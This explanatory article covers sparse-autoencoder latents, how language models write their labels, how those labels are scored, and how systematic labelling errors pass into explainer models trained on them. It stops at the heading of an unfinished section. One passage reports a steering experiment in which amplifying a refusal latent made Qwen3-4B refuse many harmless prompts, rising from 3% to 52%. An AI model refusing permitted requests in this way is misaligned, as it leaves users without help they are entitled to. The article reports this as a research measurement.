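# Sparse-autoencoder labels as training data: how errors in the labels reach the models trained on them

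## What is a sparse-autoencoder latent, and what does its label claim?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It breaks each snapshot of that activity into a few components, called *latents*, drawn from a stock of thousands or millions. Many latents become active on one recognisable kind of text, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge or discussions of neuroscience. People can't describe millions of latents by hand, so a second language model usually writes a short description of each one, called its *label*, based on texts that activate it.

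Since 2025, researchers have also used these labels as training data. They pair each label with a vector from inside the model and train a language model to produce the label when it receives the vector. The resulting model, called an *explainer*, turns activation vectors into words, and researchers hope it can do so even for vectors that nobody has labelled. An explainer also learns the mistakes in its labels, and the harm depends on the kind of mistake. Scattered errors, which differ from latent to latent without a shared pattern, tend to average out in training, but training cannot separate systematic errors, which recur in the same form across many similar latents, from correct labels.

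### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. Many SAEs take their input from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, while others take the output of one sub-layer.

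Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that it represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from both hypotheses in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes their SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

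A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but two random directions in it are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 1/√4096, or 0.016. Among 32,768 random directions, eight times the number of dimensions, even the closest of the half-billion pairs has a cosine of only about 0.09. A model can therefore hold far more concepts than it has dimensions, with slight interference, provided that few of them are present at once. It is less certain that models work this way throughout. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) claim only that several lines of evidence support this picture for "a significant fraction" of activations, and they list truly non-linear features among the open problems.

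### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to recover these directions without anyone telling it what they are. Given an activation vector **x** with *n* entries, it computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder, which produces *M* numbers, one for each latent, where *M* is much larger than *n*. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes negative values. JumpReLU, which Lieberum and colleagues use, zeroes values below a positive threshold that the SAE learns separately for each latent. TopK keeps only the *K* largest values. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub>. Column *i*, written **d**<sub>*i*</sub>,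 is the *decoder direction* of latent *i*. When the latent is active, it adds a multiple of this vector to the reconstruction.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second counts the active latents, and λ sets how heavily each one is penalised. Templeton and colleagues instead penalise the sum of the activation values, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Without that factor, the SAE could lower its penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token in each of their SAEs, the largest of which had about 34 million latents. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and whatever an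 SAE fails to reconstruct has no latent and therefore no label.

In a toy example, a model has two-dimensional activations and represents three concepts: bridges, French text and apologies. Their directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE has three latents with these decoder directions. Its encoder uses the same vectors, all biases are zero, the activation function is ReLU, and λ is 0.1.

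| Concepts in the text, each at strength 2 | Activation **x** | Latent values | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Bridges, French | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When one concept is present, the SAE recovers it perfectly. When two are present, the right latents fire at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so no latent fires and the loss is zero, even though the text contains every concept the model represents. The model itself has already lost the information. Interference is much milder in thousands of dimensions, but the example shows why the scheme depends on sparsity.

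Many sources call the SAE's units "features". Lieberum and colleagues call them "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent. The distinction matters because a label is assigned to a latent, but its readers mostly want to know about the concept.

### Two claims in one label

Suppose the texts on which the first toy latent fires most strongly all concern bridges, and the labelling model labels it "bridges". Read strictly, the label means that when the latent is active, the text has to do with bridges. Templeton and colleagues call this property specificity. They tested it by having Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate activating texts from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (the description cleanly fits the highlighted text). They tested only latents they had picked for their straightforward interpretations, so the results show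 that specific latents exist but not how common they are. Even a latent that fires only on texts about bridges could miss most such texts.

People often take the same word to make a stronger claim, that the model *uses* the latent to think about bridges. Publishers encourage this reading. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, defines features as "the internal concepts a model uses to generate output". A tutorial by Google PAIR, a Google research group, moves from collecting the texts that activate a latent to a map of the features that the model uses "to reason". Activating texts show that the latent correlates with a kind of text. They cannot show that the model uses the latent, because a model may carry information that has no effect on what it writes next.

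Testing the stronger claim requires an intervention, which is why Templeton and colleagues list "influence on behavior" as a separate thing to establish. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran one on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They looked for a latent connected with refusing requests and added a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream while the model wrote its answers. In Qwen3-4B, the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts of XSTest, a benchmark for refusals, rose from 68.5% to 95%, while adding the direction of a random latent lowered it to about 2%. The latent does affect refusal, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 3% to 52%, so a label such as "refuses dangerous requests" would have been too narrow. He and colleagues had also chosen this latent because it steered best among the candidates,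 so the experiment is weak evidence about a latent chosen from a public collection because its label sounds right.

The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder direction is a separate vector that the latent adds when it does. Lieberum and colleagues initialize the encoder and decoder matrices as transposes of each other, then let them diverge during training. A label describes the texts that make the latent fire, so a training pair that matches the label with the decoder direction assumes that the label also describes that direction.

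### From the model to the explainer

To build an explainer, researchers first run a language model on a large body of text, save its activations and train an SAE on them. They then run text through the model and the SAE together and record where each latent fires. A labelling model receives some of these texts and writes a label for each latent. In the basic version that *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes, the labelling model also receives texts on which the latent has a low value, and must name what only the high-valued texts share. Finally, the researchers train the explainer on the vectors and labels. Errors can arise in the latents, the labels and the explainer's training.

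A latent can be faulty even when its label correctly describes when it fires. The loss is low when the SAE reconstructs well with few active latents, and it doesn't measure whether those latents match the model's concepts. Suppose we add a fourth latent to the toy SAE, with the direction (0.5, 0.87), halfway between bridges and French, and switch to JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.5. A French text about bridges now activates only the fourth latent, at strength 2, the reconstruction is perfect, and the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.1. The label "French texts about bridges" would be accurate, but the model has only the two separate concepts. Lieberum and colleagues note that SAEs have learned such spurious combinations in toy models, and they leave open whether SAEs find the "true" concepts of a real model.

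There is some evidence that the match is imperfect in practice. Peng and colleagues summarise a study that tried 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own activations. Peng and colleagues attribute this to information lost in reconstruction and still defend SAEs as a way of discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. Their defence is reasonable, but a training set for an explainer also needs labels that describe their vectors correctly.

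Even a sound latent can get a wrong label, because a few examples rarely settle how broad the description should be. One latent in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is described as "Transit infrastructure". The texts shown for it mention a bridge that every train line has to cross, an underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, the approaches to bridges and tunnels, an aqueduct and the Transbay Tube. "Bridges and tunnels" would fit these at least as well, and so might "places where traffic has to squeeze through". Of the three descriptions, only "Transit infrastructure" implies that the latent should activate on a text about bus depots. If a labelling model tends to choose the broad phrase, it will do so for thousands of latents, making the error systematic.

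The last stage is supervised learning on pairs, with a vector as the input and its label as the desired output. Injection puts the vector directly into the explainer's forward pass, and training adjusts the explainer's parameters to make each successive word of the label more probable. After many thousands of pairs, the explainer gives a new vector the kind of label that similar vectors had in training. For example, a hundred latents with similar directions might all respond to bridges. If ten have wrong labels, each wrong in its own way, "bridges" remains the most probable answer, and the explainer may well describe those ten better than their own labels do. If eighty are labelled "San Francisco", because the labelling model's examples often featured the Golden Gate Bridge, the explainer learns to answer "San Francisco". Training can also go wrong with perfect labels, for instance when the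 explainer learns the usual phrasing of labels and makes too little use of the vector.

### Who publishes labelled latents

Most publicly available labels come through Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each latent that shows its label and activating texts. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and four terabytes of data, and according to Neuronpedia's *fall update*, anyone can download the labels in bulk. Most of the SAEs come from other sources.

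Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs, each with between about 16,000 and a million latents, and over 30 million latents in total. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs with 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer and some with a million at four depths in each model (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the same team says it has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but hopes the release will be useful to others.

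The two main sources of SAEs for Meta's models are *Llama Scope* and Goodfire. *Llama Scope* (2024), from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, is a suite of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE has roughly 32,000 or 128,000 latents, for a total of about 21 million if the suite is split evenly between the two widths. Neuronpedia hosts these SAEs with searchable explanations. Goodfire has released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and offers feature labels for the 70B model's SAE, which is at layer 50.

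Labelling Gemma Scope's 30 million latents by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 250 working years. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an open pipeline that uses language models to write the labels, and applied it to millions of latents across several models. Neuronpedia also labels latents automatically. Its update lists Gemma Scope SAEs at five layers of Gemma 2 9B and three layers of the instruction-tuned version, with two widths at each layer. These SAEs alone have about 1.2 million latents.

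The totals overstate how much an explainer can learn from these collections. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, 65% of latents did not fire on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves a labelling model with nothing to describe. Other latents are near-copies of each other. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of their 30 million latents probably overlap, and a latent in a small SAE often splits into several more specialised ones in a larger SAE. A million labels therefore provide far fewer than a million independent training examples, and a labelling model that mislabels one near-copy may well make the same mistake on the others.

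## How are the labels written?

The standard labelling procedure predates the SAEs it is now used on. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied it to single neurons of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. They showed the much larger GPT-4 some texts on which a neuron was active and asked it for a short explanation of the pattern. When OpenAI announced the work, it acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

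Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the procedure to latents in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and gave examples from several levels of activation to the labelling model. Templeton and colleagues reused that pipeline on Claude 3 Sonnet. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues then built an open pipeline, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and released it as a library called Delphi.

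### From a corpus to a phrase

Delphi first runs ten million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, in passages of 256 tokens, and records where each latent fires. The choice of text determines which latents can get a label. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents, 15% never fired on this sample, and roughly another 15% fired at most 200 times. The share that never fired fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, and to 1% with 256-token passages from the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

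For each latent, Delphi then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent fires. It puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and lists their activation values after the passage. This format is easier to read than the one Bills and colleagues used. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, the earlier format put every token on its own line next to its activation value.

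Llama 3.1 70B Instruct receives the passages with a prompt to describe concisely what they have in common, without dwelling on uninformative examples or listing possible interpretations. The last line of the reply becomes the label. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million labels cost $200 at these settings.

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a real latent that fires in passages containing "will return to about its", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The label generated for it begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and adds that these words often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift. All four fragments involve going back, so "going back or returning" would have been shorter and closer. Read literally, the label's opening also covers "walk towards" and "rise". The label isn't exactly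 wrong, but an explainer trained on it would learn to start with the broad category.

### What the choices change

A latent's label can depend heavily on which examples the labelling model is given. One latent in the Gemma 2 9B SAE fires most strongly on texts about buffers. When the labelling model was given the latent's strongest examples, it wrote a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates, shields or protects. When it was given a sample across all activation levels, it wrote a label that covered buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The latent evidently responds in part to spelling, which showed up only in the weaker examples.

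For a second latent, the wider sample produced a worse label. The strongest examples led to a label about food, often leftovers, while the sample across all activation levels led to a label about words before or after prepositions and articles, which could apply to almost any English sentence.

Paulo and colleagues compared such labels by their detection scores. A judge model sees only the label and sorts passages into activating and non-activating ones, so guessing gives about 0.5. The wider sample raised the score of the buffer label from 0.74 to 0.93 and lowered that of the food label from 0.89 to 0.54. They also varied the recipe over a test set of more than 500 latents:

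| What they varied | Setting | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of examples | Strongest only | 0.72 |
| | Random | 0.74 |
| | Fixed number from each activation level | 0.74 |
| Number of examples | 10 | 0.71 |
| | 20 | 0.72 |
| | 40 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.73 |
| Activation values in the prompt | Absent | 0.73 |
| | Present | 0.74 |
| Who writes the label | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 |
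| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 |
| | A human (100 latents only) | 0.74 |

None of these choices moves the median score by more than 0.05. Scores vary much more between latents, with the middle half falling between 0.63 and 0.85 under the default settings. The recipe still matters a good deal for training data, because two recipes with the same median can err in opposite directions. Labels written from the strongest examples tend to be too narrow, while labels written from the whole range are sometimes too vague to mean anything. Whoever builds the collection applies one sampling rule to every latent, so either tendency can become a systematic error.

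The length of the passages limits what a label can mention. Paulo and colleagues expect 32 tokens to be too few for latents that track something over a longer stretch of text. Their scores changed little with slightly longer or shorter passages, but this is weak evidence that the passages are long enough, because a judge who also reads short passages would have trouble noticing what they leave out.

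Delphi's labelling model is shown only passages on which the latent fires, and without contrasting examples its label can omit the latent's most obvious property. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 latents in Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly on one language, and labelled them with the tools of Paulo and colleagues. They show the labels of two latents specific to English. One describes conversational and narrative fragments with idioms and filler words, and the other describes numbers, dates, conjunctions and other structural elements of formal writing. Neither label mentions English. The examples shown for both latents are in English, so the labelling model had little to indicate that the language mattered. Adding a few French passages on which the latents did not fire might have been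 enough to get English into the labels.

A limit on length leaves no room for exceptions, and the ban on listing possible interpretations hides cases where the labelling model found two of them plausible. The label "bridges" doesn't show whether every example concerned a bridge or barely half of them did. An explainer trained on such labels gets no examples of expressing doubt.

### The labels on Neuronpedia

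Many of the labels on Neuronpedia come from a cheaper procedure than Delphi's. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an adaptation of the code by Bills and colleagues. The labelling model receives the five sentences with the strongest activations, as lists of tokens and activation values. These sentences come from a sample of about 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about three million tokens. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4o mini on 1,080 latents, 48% of their labels passed a test of whether they describe what activates the latent, compared with 46% of Neuronpedia's own. The procedure is therefore reproducible, but it shows the labelling model only the strongest activations, the same limitation that misled the model about the buffer latent.

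Neuronpedia now offers several labelling methods. Its *oai_token-act-pair* adapts the code by Bills and colleagues. A variant from May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, adds the tokens that the latent most promotes in the model's output, and instructs the labelling model to omit openings such as "phrases related to". The site's own *np_max-act* requires concise labels and shows the labelling model 24 tokens around the strongest activation. *np_max-act-logits* adds the ten most promoted tokens, in an attempt to replicate one of Anthropic's labelling methods. *np_acts-logits-general* provides the same evidence with fewer instructions and is meant for stronger models. The labelling models include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Google's Gemini Flash.

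The same latent can therefore have labels that look quite different. Neuronpedia shows two labels for a latent in layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o mini, using the oldest prompt, wrote a label that mentions "sections labeled as 'Explanation'" and related terms for clarifications or analyses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using the prompt for stronger models, wrote "explanation and document structure".

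The prompt alone can have this effect. For one unit of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a sub-layer's output from its input, Neuronpedia has two labels that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote from different prompts. One is "references to detailed explanations or descriptions" and the other is "detail". Either is usable for a person browsing the site, but when an explainer is trained on a mixture of styles, the vector doesn't indicate which style to produce. The site prints the prompt and the model beneath each label, so someone building training data can separate the labels by how they were made.

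Delphi's labels are available too. Paulo and colleagues released them with Neuronpedia for several sets of SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Labels from a latent's effect on the output

All of these recipes rely mainly on the texts that make a latent fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a label should also cover how the latent affects the model's output. Their main example is a latent that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model produces words related to war. Only the two observations together suggest that the latent contributes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

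They propose two ways of getting at the output side. The first, VocabProj, requires no text at all. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix *W*<sub>*U*</sub>, which turns the final activation vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. VocabProj applies this matrix directly to the decoder direction **d**<sub>*i*</sub>:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

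LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step. The largest entries of **w** belong to the tokens that the latent promotes most directly, and the smallest to those it suppresses. A labelling model receives the top and bottom 50 tokens and describes them. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random prompts with the latent fixed at a high value and records which logits change most on average. It measures the latent's actual effect on the output, including what later layers do with the vector, which VocabProj ignores.

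VocabProj has a particular attraction for anyone training an explainer on decoder directions, because it derives the label from the decoder direction itself.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran an input test and an output test on the labels. For the input test, a model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had the higher mean activation. For the output test, a judge was given the label and three sets of texts, and had to pick the set generated with the latent amplified. The other two sets were generated with other latents, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time. On residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj labels passed the output test 56.5% of the time, against 49.2% for labels from activating texts. VocabProj labels can do much worse than labels from activating texts on the input test. On SAEs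 trained on the MLP sub-layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they passed it 20.2% of the time, against 56.4%. Labels written from all three kinds of evidence together passed it 62.7% of the time on the same SAEs.

An explainer trained on VocabProj labels alone would thus be a poor guide to what a text contains. The combined labels look better on both tests, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy. They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the latents, described complementary aspects for 23%, and had no clear relation for 13%. For the other 23%, the output label was more abstract. An explainer can therefore get quite different training targets from two labels that are both right about the same latent.

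Output-based methods also help with latents that have no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that were dead according to Neuronpedia's data, and built prompts from the tokens and labels that their methods had produced. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9.1% of the MLP latents. Neither method works well for a latent whose meaning doesn't correspond to words, such as one that tracks a token's position.

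The usual method takes far more compute than VocabProj or TokenChange. For the neurons in the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate 3.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations for the usual method, 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> for VocabProj and 9.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> for TokenChange. The first figure is almost exactly what their formula gives for running three million tokens through the model, so it seems to leave out the compute used by the labelling model, which all three methods need.

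### Testing a label while writing it

In the standard procedure, the labelling model gets no feedback on its explanation. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's response to them. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi applied revision and falsification to SAE latents in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025). Later work uses agents, which are language models that choose their own next step. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for example, refines an explanation for three rounds by default.

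*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems, built around GPT-5. The system starts from the ten texts that activate a latent most and writes several competing hypotheses, at least one of which should concern text that does not activate the latent. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence, runs it through the model being studied and measures the latent's activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries a different sentence. When it has settled every hypothesis or run out of turns, it combines the accepted ones into a label.

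The test sentences supply the contrasts that Delphi's labelling model lacks. For a latent in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the one-pass baseline produced a label about land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems, animals or planets. SAGE found that the latent responds to the word "terrestrial" and to fragments of it. As with the buffer latent, the first label described a meaning, although the latent was mostly responding to a string of letters. Han and colleagues picked their examples to show SAGE at its best, so the examples provide little evidence of how common this mistake is. It is still a plausible systematic error, because a language model asked what some texts have in common will readily answer with a topic.

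Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten latents in each of four layers of three models. They measured how often sentences written from the label drove the latent above half of its highest known activation. Averaged over the twelve layers, the rate was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. SAGE's labelling process includes this same task, which probably raises its score. The correlation between activations predicted from the label and the real ones differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

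The improvement requires far more tokens. SAGE uses roughly 26,500 to 31,500 per turn, depending on the number of initial hypotheses, while Delphi's 40 passages contain 1,280. Even one turn for each of a million latents would take more than 26 billion tokens. The labels are also long and technical, with notes on "spillover" and on what leaves the latent at baseline, so an explainer trained on them would learn a very different way of writing.

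### Asking the model itself

The alternative that takes the least compute uses neither a corpus nor a second model. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) ask the model under study for the meaning of the word "X". At an early layer, they replace the residual stream at the position of "X" with the latent's decoder direction, multiplied by a number called the scale. The model then completes the sentence as though the vector were a word. Trained explainers use the same kind of injection, but this method needs no training.

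The method is very sensitive to the scale of the vector. If the scale is too low, the vector has little effect and the model gives a range of contradictory answers. If it is too high, the answers become generic, along the lines of "a word or phrase that refers to something specific". The best scale also differs between latents, so someone has to read the answers at many scales or find a rule for choosing one.

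Kharlapenko and colleagues combine two measurements. Self-similarity is the cosine between the decoder direction and the residual stream at layer 16, at the last token of the prompt. It shows whether the vector's content has reached the place where the answer begins, but it keeps rising after the answers have turned generic. Entropy measures how undecided the model is about the first word of its answer. It often has a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, near the best explanation, and it grows at high scales. After normalising both, they rank the scales by

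$$\text{composite} = \alpha\cdot\text{self-similarity} - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{entropy}$$

where α sets the balance between the two. They did not tune α extensively.

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested self-explanation on half of the latents in a layer-6 SAE for Gemma 2B, using 32 scales from 0 to 200. Llama 70B judged that the top three answers agreed with Neuronpedia's label in about 54% of cases. The researchers then read 100 of the disagreements themselves. By a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was correct in 33 cases and only Neuronpedia's label in 9. By a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. GPT-3.5 wrote Neuronpedia's labels for this SAE from a few top examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about current labels.

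Much of the gap between the two standards comes from the difference between a word and its meaning. One latent fires strongly on the word "compile" and weakly on some synonyms. Neuronpedia's label named the word, while the self-explanation gave the broader meaning. Another latent fires on words that begin with "Char", and the model described it as something like a gift or something charming, apparently because of "charity" and "charming". A second prompt, which asks the model to repeat "X" four times, recovers the string in some of these cases.

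The model's own answers are therefore also biased towards meaning, even though it produces them without any activating texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of injection to train an explainer, finetuning the model's later layers to describe the injected decoder direction.

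## How is the quality of a label measured?

Different methods often give the same latent different labels, so researchers need scores to compare them. For most of these scores, a language model uses the label to predict the latent's behaviour, and the score measures how well those predictions match the real behaviour. Reference agreement instead compares an explainer's output with an existing label. The choice of score matters for training data because anyone who keeps only the highest-scoring labels also favours whatever kind of label that score rates highly.

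### Simulation

Bills and colleagues scored their explanations by *simulation*. The judge reads the label and a text, and predicts how strongly the neuron or latent activates on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the real ones *a*:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2\,\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

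Suppose a latent has the value 8 on "bridge" in "The bridge was very old" and is zero on the other four tokens. If the judge predicts 10 for "bridge" and zero elsewhere, the correlation is 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. If the judge predicts 10 for both "bridge" and "old", the correlation falls to 0.61, and if it predicts 10 only for "old", the correlation is −0.25.

A label can therefore get a low simulation score even when it describes the right kind of text. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent labeled as firing on URLs with query parameters. It fires on only some parts of each URL, and the judge can't predict which parts from the label, so the simulation score is 0.19. But researchers usually run simulation on texts that activate the latent, with extra weight on those that activate it most strongly, so a label's score drops little if the label also fits thousands of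 texts on which the latent doesn't fire.

Scoring labels costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring a million labels on 100 texts each with Llama 70B would cost about $36,000 by simulation and $5,900 by detection, compared with $200 to write them. The simulation figure assumes a shortcut that needs the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which the providers of leading closed models don't reveal. Without the shortcut, simulation costs about five times more.

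### Detection and fuzzing

*Detection* is the sorting test behind the scores in the previous section. The judge sees five texts at a time. For each latent, Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating texts. The judge doesn't need to know where in the text the latent fires, so detection penalizes imprecision about the exact token less than simulation does.

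*Fuzzing* also tests whether the label fits the specific tokens on which the latent fires. Some texts have marks around those tokens, and others have marks around the wrong ones. The judge decides whether every marked token fits the label. The URL label scores 0.97 because the judge only has to recognise that a marked piece of a URL belongs to a URL.

A label can score very differently on fuzzing and detection. One label in the same study describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, and the latent fires on the word "is" in phrases like "this is technically correct syntax". The label scores 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. It describes the right words, but such verbs are so common in English that the judge can't use them to tell which texts activate the latent.

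Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and 0.44 between detection and simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted texts, and these ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. This is only modest evidence that fuzzing is the best of the three, because the highest rating was meant for labels that describe "the activation of the tokens", which is close to what fuzzing measures.

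### A broad label and a narrow one

Suppose a latent fires on texts about structures that carry traffic over or under an obstacle. One labelling model has labelled it "transport infrastructure" and another "suspension bridges". A judge uses each label to sort eight texts:

| Text | Latent fires | "Transport infrastructure" | "Suspension bridges" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cables of the Golden Gate Bridge need paint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
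| A stone bridge crosses the stream | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trains run through a tunnel under the bay | Yes | Yes | No |
| The aqueduct carries boats across the valley | Yes | Yes | No |
| The bus depot reopens on Monday | No | Yes | No |
| The soup needs more salt | No | No | No |
| She lost the chess final | No | No | No |
| Parliament debated the budget | No | No | No |

Precision is the share of accepted texts that really activate the latent, and recall is the share of activating texts that the judge accepts. F1 combines them:

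$$F_1 = \frac{2\,PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of activating texts that the judge accepts, *FN* the number of activating texts that it rejects, and *FP* the number of non-activating texts that it accepts. The broad label has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.89. The narrow label has a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40 and it scores much lower on detection than the broad label.

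This result depends heavily on the choice of non-activating texts. The next table keeps the four activating texts and changes only the non-activating ones, assuming that the judge given the broad label accepts every text about transport.

| Non-activating texts | Broad label: precision | Broad label: F1 | Narrow label: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, none about transport | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 4, one about transport | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
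| 4, all about transport | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 96, a quarter about transport | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Across the first three rows, the broad label's F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.67 as the non-activating texts become more similar to the activating ones. The second and fourth rows have the same proportion of texts about transport, but the fourth has many more non-activating texts, and there the narrow label scores a higher F1 than the broad one.

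The third row also shows how easy it is to get a fairly high F1. When half of the texts activate the latent, a judge that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Its accuracy, the share of texts it sorts correctly, is only 0.5. In the fourth row, high accuracy is easy to get instead, because a judge that rejects everything is right 96% of the time.

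Real tests mostly resemble the first row. Paulo and colleagues note that most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so random non-activating texts rarely have anything to do with the label. They point out that such texts can't show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts, because the word hardly ever appears in them. They suggest looking for harder examples among the texts that activate latents with similar decoder directions. They also cite earlier findings that many labels fail to distinguish a latent from its close neighbours. If so, a training set can contain high-scoring labels that would fit a neighbouring latent just as well.

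Scores on balanced test sets also don't show how often a label would raise a false alarm in ordinary text. For their language-specific latents, Andrylie and colleagues report an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64. If half of the test texts activated the latent, the judge wrongly accepted about 11% of the texts that did not. For a latent that fires on one text in a thousand, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.6%. Some of those errors come from the judge, but a precision of 0.85 still means little unless the reader knows what share of the test texts were activating.

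*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) runs sanity checks on evaluation metrics, using data with missing or extra labels, and attributes the failures to the metrics' poor performance on imbalanced data. The paper advises against relying on a metric that fails these checks, though passing them doesn't show that a metric is good.

### Generation

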